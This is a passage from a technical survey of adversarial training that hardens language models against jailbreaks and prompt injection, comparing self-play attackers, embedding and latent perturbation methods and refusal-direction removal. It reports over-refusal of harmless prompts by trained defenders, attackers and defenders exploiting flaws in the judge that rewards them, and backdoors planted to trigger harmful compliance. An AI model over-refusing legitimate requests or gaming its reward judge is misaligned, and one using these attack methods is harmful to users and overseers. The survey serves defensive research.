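Training against a moving attacker gave better results than training on fixed attacks in five of the six comparisons, most clearly on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.33% across their safety benchmarks. The two methods took about the same time when the researchers also included ordinary fine-tuning to keep the model conversational, as in the table.

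It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the attacker changing during training and how much from it being stronger. The fixed attacker in AdvGame had learned only to produce rewrites in the right format, so it was weak as well as static. Neither group tested a strong fixed attacker.

There is some evidence that the attacker's strength matters. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained attackers and defenders with GRPO, in a method called AdvGRPO. Before this training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against their defender, Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of the time. Training against an attacker of the same size reduced this to 31.7%, and training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced it to 21.2%. The defender trained against the larger attacker was also more cautious, complying with 88.8% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, compared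 with 95.6% for the one trained against the smaller attacker.

AdvGRPO trains the attacker on its own first, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding good ones and an untrained attacker soon stops succeeding. Skipping this step raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, although results varied widely over the three runs. Removing a model's refusals also produces a weaker attacker than training does. Against GPT-4.1, models with their refusals removed succeeded on 11% to 55% of requests, while the trained attackers succeeded on about 70% to 91%. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a static attacker during the defender's training, so their results don't show whether an attacker that keeps changing works better than a static one.

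The search space still limits what these methods protect against. AdvGame penalizes its attacker for straying far from ordinary text, so the defender trains only on readable prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%, but it cut the success rate of GCG, which adds unreadable suffixes, only from 61.6% to 25.3%. R2D2, by contrast, resisted GCG much better than it resisted PAIR.

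### Keeping the attacks varied

The basic objective does not reward variety. An attacker can earn a high reward by repeating one tactic that works on most requests, and a defender trained on its attacks may learn to resist little else.

A defender that keeps learning can discourage the attacker from relying on one tactic, because a tactic works less well once the defender resists it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. When only the attacker trained, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even though it started from varied requests. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 when only the attacker trained and 4.6 in self-play. The attacker's private reasoning also seems to help keep attacks diverse, since self-play without it produced the least diverse attacks.

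But an attacker can still narrow to a few framings when the defender is learning too, as AdvGRPO's did. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choice more random. One was hard to tune and increased diversity only slightly. The other kept the word choice random, but the same tactic still dominated. Because one tactic can be worded in many ways, they suggest rewarding new tactics directly, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, or adding jailbreaks from other sources.

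They suspect that this narrowness explains why their defender did poorly on DAN. After training, attacks from that collection still succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%, while the success rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 4.7%.

### Exploiting the judge

Reinforcement learning tends to find flaws in whatever produces the reward. An attacker can earn reward for replies that the judge wrongly labels harmful, and a defender can earn reward for replies that the judge wrongly labels safe.

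Some flaws come from the way the reward combines the judge's verdicts. Paulus and colleagues point out that if the attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker for making the defender comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The attacker then no longer maximizes exactly the loss the developer minimizes, as the equality with DRO requires, but it concentrates on the errors that matter to the developer.

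It also matters whether the judge compares replies or scores them separately. AdvGame's judge compares two replies. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each reply separately, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Rewards during training looked better with separate scores, so a developer watching only the rewards would have chosen the worse method. They don't claim that comparisons are always better, and an improved scoring model might close some of the gap.

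Other flaws need specific fixes. AdvGRPO gives the defender no reward for answering an English request largely in non-Latin script, which could confuse the judge. It also gives the attacker no credit for a prompt whose formatting suggests that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself, as often happened in multi-turn conversations.

*ARES* (2026) repairs the judge, a reward model, as well as the chat model. It combines topics, personas, tactics and goals into attack prompts and looks for cases where both models fail. It fine-tunes the reward model on these cases, then uses it to train the chat model. This can fix errors that the search finds, but those errors have to be identified without relying on the faulty reward model.

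The best evidence that a defender has learned more than how to satisfy its judge comes from changing the judge. Liu and colleagues found that a defender trained with the classifier Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard. Self-RedTeam also lowered the success of PAIR and AutoDAN when a separate HarmBench classifier did the scoring. These checks make it unlikely that the gains depend on one judge's quirks, but they would not reveal a harmful reply that all the judges miss.

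### Refusing a style instead of a request

CHASE's results on XSTest suggest that its defender learned to treat fiction and role-play as signs of harm. The training data would encourage this, because the harmful prompts included the attacker's rewrites, many of which used such framings, while the benign examples were ordinary Alpaca requests. A defender could therefore do well in training by refusing prompts with these framings regardless of the underlying request.

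One remedy is to disguise harmless requests as well. Half of Self-RedTeam's seed requests are benign, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious without making them harmful. The attacker is rewarded when the defender refuses one. In terms of DRO, this extends the ambiguity set to benign requests. The method depends on how accurately the classifier checks that a rewritten request is still harmless.

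Self-RedTeam raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 92.4% to 94.9%. The comparison with CHASE's 44.4% on the same model is inexact because the judges differed, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On WildJailbreak's benign prompts, compliance fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and to 52.8% when the model could not reason in private before replying, so disguising benign requests was not enough by itself to keep compliance high.

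AdvGame also disguises benign requests, with mixed results. Llama's compliance with XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, but its compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 94.4% of those prompts. The effect on harmless requests evidently depends on the model as well as the adversary, and a single over-refusal test can miss it.

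### The attackers OpenAI trains against

OpenAI has published accounts of the automated attackers it uses to train its products. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a webpage or something else that an AI agent reads. Unlike in misuse, the user is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that can simulate how the company's browser agent would respond to a draft attack, then revise the draft and try again. OpenAI then trained the agent on the resulting attacks.

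Its successor, GPT-Red, also looks for jailbreaks that produce prohibited content, which makes it more relevant to misuse. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it alongside a varied population of defenders so that it would learn to probe each model for weaknesses instead of relying on the quirks of one. The attacker receives no reward if it changes something a real attacker could not control. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of it to train several previous models.

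In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red's direct injections succeed only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model trained against it. This figure measures robustness to the attacker used in training. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no increase in over-refusal. The announcement gives results only for prompt injection, so it remains unclear how far the training helps against misuse.

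## Perturbing the prompt's embeddings

R2D2 uses nearly all its computation to find attacks with GCG. GCG chooses token swaps using the gradient, but it has to test them, 512 in each round, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding and replacing the token is a large change. Five rounds take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each prompt. An adversary that changes the embeddings directly can make the small changes that the gradient describes, so it has no swaps to test. Xhonneux and colleagues take ten such steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 20 passes instead of 2,570.

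### What the adversary can reach

Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens. The adversary adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$, and the perturbation set is

$$T(x)=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n):\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The adversary can move every token's embedding at once, each within its own ball of radius $\epsilon$, but it cannot add or remove tokens.

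The vocabulary is finite, so almost every point in these balls corresponds to no token. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly used radii of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, and at that size the original prompt is probably the only real text in the set. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 average lengths apart, at least 14 times the radius. Even two that point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, are 0.45 average lengths apart. *SemRoDe* (2024), which studies attacks that substitute words, likewise describes a substitution as a much larger shift than the usual training perturbation, and one that differs for each pair of words.

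### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues propose two algorithms, CAT and CAPO, with the same inner search. Given a harmful request $x$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$, the search repeats this step ten times:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta))\big)$$

This is projected gradient descent, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Pi$ is the move back to the boundary, and $\delta^*$ is the result. CAT then updates the model on the toward, away and utility losses given earlier, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For every harmful request, there are seven benign examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. CAT needs its cut-offs because the away loss tended to dominate in early experiments, and models with a very high away loss stopped answering benign requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language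 Models* (2026) discusses ways of reweighting the losses.

The refusal $y$ is the same short sentence for every request. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model trained this way may learn to open with a template refusal without learning to recover once it has begun an unsafe reply.

CAPO uses no benign data. It compares the model with the original one, $\theta_0$, through the quantity

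$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimizes $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is zero at $h=2$. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model without an attack. If the original model was three times as likely to give the refusal, training aims for a ratio of about 22. Going beyond that raises the loss again, so the optimizer has no reason to keep pushing the model away from its original behavior. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target, which made models more robust and less useful.

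The original model in this formula receives the unperturbed request. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave it the perturbed one, training became unstable. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also gives the original model the unperturbed input when training against prompt injection. The paper explains that an undefended model responds badly to an attack, so a loss that keeps the new model close to those responses works against the defense. Changing only this part of the loss reduced the success of three strong attacks by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

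### How much computation it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for a full R2D2 run, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2 therefore takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO, the factor mentioned earlier, and about 708 times as many as CAT. But they assume 2,000 steps with 32 harmful prompts per step, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight. With those settings, R2D2's search would take about 10.3 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's.

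Running times suggest a larger saving. R2D2 takes 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours, while CAT's 780 updates, at 3.2 seconds each, take about 42 minutes on one. Some of that difference comes from CAT training small added matrices on a compressed copy of the model, which is unrelated to the search.

Even ten steps may be more than the search needs. On Gemma 2B, CAPO with a single large step reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. The difference is only four requests out of 40, and the single-step version lost slightly more general knowledge.

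### Robustness to attacks written in text

The table shows results on 40 *HarmBench* requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. None of the three attacks appeared in training.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
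| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 |

CAT made every model more robust to GCG and AutoDAN. Its effect on robustness to PAIR was much less consistent. It made no difference on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral, but cut PAIR's success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%.

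Unlike the R2D2 experiments, these include a control that isolates the adversary's effect. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no perturbations. GCG then succeeded on one fewer request against Gemma and one more against Phi-3-Mini, so refusal training alone doesn't explain the improvement against GCG.

The models also became less helpful. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, of which Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% originally, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. R2D2 answered 42.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues also asked Zephyr 5,700 MMLU questions in its chat format. The CAT version refused 217 of them, and the original refused none.

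### Why robustness might carry over

The equality between adversarial training and DRO does not cover GCG prompts, because they have more tokens than the original request and so lie outside the perturbation set.

Part of the explanation may be that CAT's search and GCG both raise the probability of a harmful reply written in advance, so a model that has learned never to begin its reply that way will resist both. Beyer and colleagues found this kind of suppression in models trained with these methods. It would also help explain why the results are least consistent for PAIR, which uses no target string. But suppression alone is unlikely to have produced the large drop in PAIR's success on Zephyr.

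Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so this is weak evidence about models in general.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical account. They start from the simplified system that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length, in which one linear attention layer sees $N$ solved regression examples and predicts the value of a new point. They add a matrix $W$ that turns each point into an embedding. During training, the adversary can shift the embedding of every solved example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, it instead shifts the last $M$ points themselves by up to $\rho$, before $W$ is applied. They prove that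 the expected error under this second attack is at most

$$C\left[\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+1\right]$$

where $C$ is a constant and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions. The smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$. A larger training radius $\epsilon$ makes the bound smaller, and Fu and Wang take this as the reason that perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

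However, the bound falls because the model's predictions shrink toward zero. Suppose each point is a single number with variance 1, $N$ is very large and $W$ is a number $w$. Their solution then predicts the correct answer multiplied by

$$s=\frac{w^2}{w^2+\epsilon^2}$$

The prediction is right when $\epsilon=0$, half the correct value when $\epsilon=w$, and a tenth of it when $\epsilon=3w$. The attacker's influence is scaled by the same factor, $s$. If an attack can shift the $\epsilon=0$ model's answer by $k$ times the correct value, the worst-case error after training is $(1-s)+sk$ times the correct value. With $k=3$, increasing $\epsilon$ from 0 to $w$ reduces this multiple from 3 to 2. With $k=0.5$, the same increase raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the bound has fallen.

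A larger radius thus helps only against attacks that would do more damage than giving no answer. The bound also never falls below a constant, which in the proof is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero.

Another gap in the proof is that it treats $W$ as fixed when minimizing the training loss, although $W$ is also trained. If $W$ could grow freely, training could make shifts of size $\epsilon$ negligible by enlarging every embedding, without making the model more robust to changes in the points themselves.

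### What separates the theory from a chat model

The theory shares most of its simplifications with the earlier work on suffix length, including linear attention and an untargeted adversary. The most important one for explaining why robustness carries over to text is that the "input" attack is itself a small continuous shift. Shifting a point by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\rho$ times the largest singular value of $W$. If $\epsilon$ is at least that large, the perturbations used in training already include the attack, so robustness to it needs no further explanation.

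Fu and Wang defend the analogy by noting that a language model also embeds tokens by multiplying with a matrix, if we write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1. That is correct, but replacing a token moves the 1 to another position, which changes the list by a distance of $\sqrt2$ in one jump. The theory doesn't cover jumps to points outside the ball, and it doesn't explain why such a small radius is enough in practice or why CAT sometimes stops suffixes but not PAIR.

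### ER-CAT

The theory did suggest a change to the training method. The bound is smaller when the largest singular values are not too large and the smallest not too small. With $\epsilon=1$, for example, singular values of 3 and 1 give $\sum_i\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)=82/2=41$, while 2 and 2 give 32/17, or about 1.9. ER-CAT therefore adds the term

$$\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

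to CAT's loss, where the $\sigma_i$ are now the singular values of the language model's embedding matrix, $\bar\sigma$ is their mean, and $\beta$ is a weight unrelated to CAPO's. This adds between one and a half and three and a half minutes to training runs that take up to about 16.

Fu and Wang tested both methods on six models with 100 harmful requests. They used six attacks, four that add suffixes plus PAIR and DeepInception, and the table shows the average success rate across them. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

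| Model | Attack success: untrained | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: untrained | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
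| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The results for ER-CAT are more mixed than Fu and Wang suggest when they conclude that it gives a better balance of robustness and usefulness. It made Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 more robust with a small loss of helpfulness, and Vicuna and Mistral more helpful with a small loss of robustness. On Llama-3.1 it did worse on both measures, clearly so on helpfulness, and on Gemma it made almost no difference.

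It is also unclear whether the new term caused the improvements. ER-CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more helpful and less robust. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, and the comparison did not include $\beta=0$. The radius was 0.05 throughout, so the experiments don't test the theory's main prediction either.

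They do show that CAT can reduce clean performance much more than the MT-Bench scores suggested. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, even with cut-offs that Fu and Wang had relaxed to preserve helpfulness. PAIR's success rate on the same model fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, a far bigger drop than Xhonneux and colleagues found on an earlier version of Mistral. Some of that extra robustness may have arisen only because the model had become worse at answering anything.

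### A set both too large and too small

The embedding ball is an ambiguity set in which the distance between two prompts is the largest shift in any token's embedding, and prompts with different numbers of tokens are infinitely far apart. Dong, Ji and colleagues had already criticized such sets as "not inclusive enough or unnecessarily large" in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021).

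Researchers trained text classifiers to withstand attacks that replace words with synonyms. They perturbed each word's embedding within the smallest convex set containing the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, instead of within a ball. When an attack replaced words in movie reviews, one network's accuracy was 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% after training with a ball and 79.0% after training with the convex set. The methods also differed in other ways, including the loss.

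Most points in the new set are mixtures of several synonyms rather than actual words, so Dong and colleagues added a penalty that steers the adversary toward single words. The penalty raised accuracy under one substitution attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, and accuracy on unattacked text from 80.6% to 82.2%. This suggests that training on points that don't correspond to words can reduce both robustness and accuracy on unattacked text. However, the approach needs a list of permitted substitutes for each word, and no such list could cover all the ways of rewording a harmful request.

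Chen and colleagues found a case in which training on optimized embeddings worked worse than training on fixed text. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into prompt injections and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Attacks then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text. Accuracy on a knowledge test was as low as 25.9%, compared with 46.7% for fixed text. However, the vectors could move anywhere instead of staying within a ball around the prompt, and the test attacks resembled the fixed text used to train the baseline. The result still suggests that perturbations that take little compute don't always beat ordinary text.

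The set is too small because a paraphrase usually has a different number of tokens, which puts it outside the set at every radius. This fits with the failures on translated and past-tense requests that Hu and colleagues report. A larger radius could only add rewordings with the same number of tokens, and it would add many other prompts too. If all embeddings had the average length and were at right angles to each other, a ball around one of them would contain no other token at a radius below 1.41 times that length, and the whole vocabulary at a radius above it. The set would then include every prompt with the same number of tokens, and the toward loss would train the model to refuse harmless prompts.

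Moving the center of the ball works better. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, had a language model paraphrase harmful requests persuasively, then perturbed the embeddings of the paraphrases. They compared this with each ingredient alone on Zephyr 7B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Any of seven attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
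| Perturbed requests (CAT) | 12.5% | 55.0% | 27.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases, unperturbed | 55.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Mostly perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Perturbing embeddings protected mainly against suffixes, while paraphrasing protected mainly against rewording. Either method alone left most requests open to at least one attack. Judging by the XSTest column, perturbing embeddings also seems to cause more over-refusal than paraphrasing does. Combining the two, as MixAT does, caused less over-refusal than CAT on Zephyr but more on Llama3-8B, where the MixAT model answered 40.0% of the safe prompts and the CAT model answered 48.4%.

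## Perturbing the model's activations

Two phrasings of the same request can have very different embeddings, but their activations may be more alike in deeper layers, which reflect more of the request's meaning. Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes advantage of this by letting the adversary change inner-layer activations, usually with the same kind of gradient search that CAT runs on embeddings.

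### The argument for attacking inner layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that there are too many possible prompts for any search to find every failure. A model's inner layers represent those prompts through more compressed and abstract concepts. Slightly changing the activations that represent a concept, such as whether a request is dangerous, might therefore cause a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that triggers it. If the developer trains the model to behave well despite the change, undiscovered prompts that would cause the same failure should stop working too.

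The last step is the least certain because it assumes that undiscovered prompts cause failures through activations similar to the ones the adversary produced. Prompts that work through different activations would still get harmful replies.

### Untargeted training

Let $f_\theta$ compute the activations at some layer, and let $g_\theta$ turn them into the model's output. Casper and colleagues solve

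$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the desired output. The adversary maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes, so for a fixed model this version satisfies the equality with DRO.

Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 4 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat. Perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the vectors inside the attention mechanism. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to keep the search away from states unrelated to the task.

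Their tests on language models, which did not include jailbreaks, modestly supported the argument. They trained Llama 2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then trained it further on desirable text alone and measured how much it forgot the undesirable text. With one dataset, LAT gave a better balance than perturbing embeddings, and with the other, all the methods performed about equally. On Redwood Research's injury data, across the range of trade-offs between clean and robust performance, LAT's improvement was only 1.1% greater than that of embedding perturbations. The corresponding figure for an image classifier facing 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack was 68%.

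Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model produce a chosen output. LAT removed them better than embedding perturbations did on one text-generation dataset, but removed the same trojans less well on the other. In some configurations, both methods made a trojan harder to remove. They conclude that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

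### Targeted training

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific failure to aim for. Let $p_\delta(y)$ and $p_\delta(\hat y)$ be the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply under a perturbation $\delta$. The search minimizes

$$-\log p_\delta(\hat y)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\delta(y)\big)$$

and the developer then trains the model to minimize

$$-\log p_\delta(y)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\delta(\hat y)\big)$$

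along with a utility loss on unperturbed benign text. The adversary tries to make the refusal less likely as well as the harmful reply more likely, whereas CAT's adversary considers only the harmful reply.

The search can still miss the worst case, because its objective is not exactly the negative of the training loss. Suppose perturbation A gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.4, while perturbation B gives them 0.3 and 0.05. The search minimizes its score, so it picks A, which scores 1.20, over B, which scores 1.26. But B has the higher training loss, 3.35 against 1.61. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoids this mismatch in its version of targeted LAT, where the adversary maximizes the same difference between the two replies' losses that the model minimizes.

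Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, which typically worked better than perturbing one layer. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens. They limited the $L_2$ norm (Euclidean length) of each layer's perturbation separately and chose the limits by trial. The total change can exceed any of these limits, because the residual stream carries the change at layer 8 forward and the perturbations at later layers add to it. The version of this method in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* limits the norm to 6.0, perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, and takes 16 steps to search for each perturbation.

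Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat with both latent and embedding perturbations. The resulting model was more robust on average than models trained with R2D2 or embedding perturbations alone, and it matched or beat the R2D2 model on all but one of nine measures of robustness and general performance. But embedding perturbations alone had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little room for latent perturbations to help.

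R2D2 took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while the combined method took 9 times as many, a reduction of about 729-fold. In processor-hours, the reduction was only about 36-fold, probably because a processor can run many of GCG's forward passes in parallel. Embedding perturbations alone also took 9 times as many passes as refusal training, so the reduction doesn't require latent perturbations.

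The Llama 3 experiment left more room for improvement. The table gives scores and attack success rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG suffix.

| Training | MMLU | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
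| Refusals only | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusals with embedding and latent perturbations | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR, which it made more successful. Adding perturbations reduced every attack's success rate but also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points. No run perturbed only the embeddings, so the table doesn't show how much of either effect comes from perturbing the inner layers.

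In the comparison described earlier, untargeted training reduced general performance less than targeted training did, but it left the model much more vulnerable to two attacks, prefilling and GCG. This may be because an adversary that only suppresses refusal can make the model produce nonsense or change the subject. The model then gets little practice at recovering when it is about to comply, which is the position prefilling puts it in.

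Another experiment tests the original argument more directly. Other researchers had planted a backdoor in each of five models, a secret keyword that made the model comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the developer knew roughly what the harmful behavior looked like but not the keyword. They trained the models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies, both with and without latent perturbations. A separate model then scored replies to prompts containing the keyword, giving safer replies higher scores. For one keyword, the average score was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after training with perturbations. Training with perturbations removed all five backdoors, while ordinary training did little to remove any of them.

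The adversary had therefore found failures that the developer could not have triggered with a prompt. Untargeted training gave mixed results on a similar problem, which suggests that knowing which behavior to look for helps. But the comparison is loose, because Casper and colleagues planted triggers that elicited strings of nonsense rather than harmful compliance.

### Removing the refusal direction

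If a model's decision to refuse depends on a few activations that the developer can identify, the adversary may not need to search for a perturbation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the residual stream at every layer largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

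Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, built a training method on this, called ReFAT. Let $h(x)$ be the activation at the last token of request $x$ in some layer, and let $H$ and $B$ be samples of harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction $\hat r$ is the vector $r$ rescaled to length 1, and the perturbation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

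$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x),\qquad h'(x)=h(x)-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h(x)$$

For example, if activations average (3, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 4) on harmless ones, the refusal direction is (1, 0). Removing it changes a harmful request's activation from (3, 5) to (0, 5). During training, ReFAT removes the direction at every layer for a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway, so the model has to learn other signs that a request is harmful. It recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations.

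The method rests on the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction. Yu and colleagues found that successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks moved activations, on average, in roughly the opposite direction to $r$. When the researchers restored the activations' component along $r$ to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks failed on each of the three models tested.

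The finding about activations is good evidence that real prompts produce changes resembling the latent perturbation, the least certain step in the argument for LAT. Restoring the direction is less informative, because adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests and would probably also stop jailbreaks that work in other ways.

They also claim that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, because the refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. Comparing against random directions is a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a gradient search could easily find a more damaging perturbation.

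The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The fourth column gives the success rate when the attacker directly removes the refusal direction, and the last gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | MT-Bench score | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 | – |
| Refusals only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 6.85 | 2 |
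| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 6.66 | 2,572 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 | 22 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 | 2.5 |

ReFAT was the most robust to PAIR on all three models, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time after ReFAT and 45.7% after CAT. But CAT and targeted LAT were more robust than ReFAT to GCG on Llama 3. This fits the earlier evidence on fixed targets, because the adversaries in CAT and targeted LAT, like GCG, raise the probability of a prewritten harmful reply, while ReFAT's adversary doesn't use one. However, the targeted LAT model was one Sheshadri and colleagues had released, trained on different data, so the adversary isn't the only difference.

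ReFAT also takes little compute. By the counts in the table, it needs about a ninth as many passes as CAT or targeted LAT, and about a thousandth as many as R2D2. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold reduction relative to R2D2, which is the ratio for forward passes alone.

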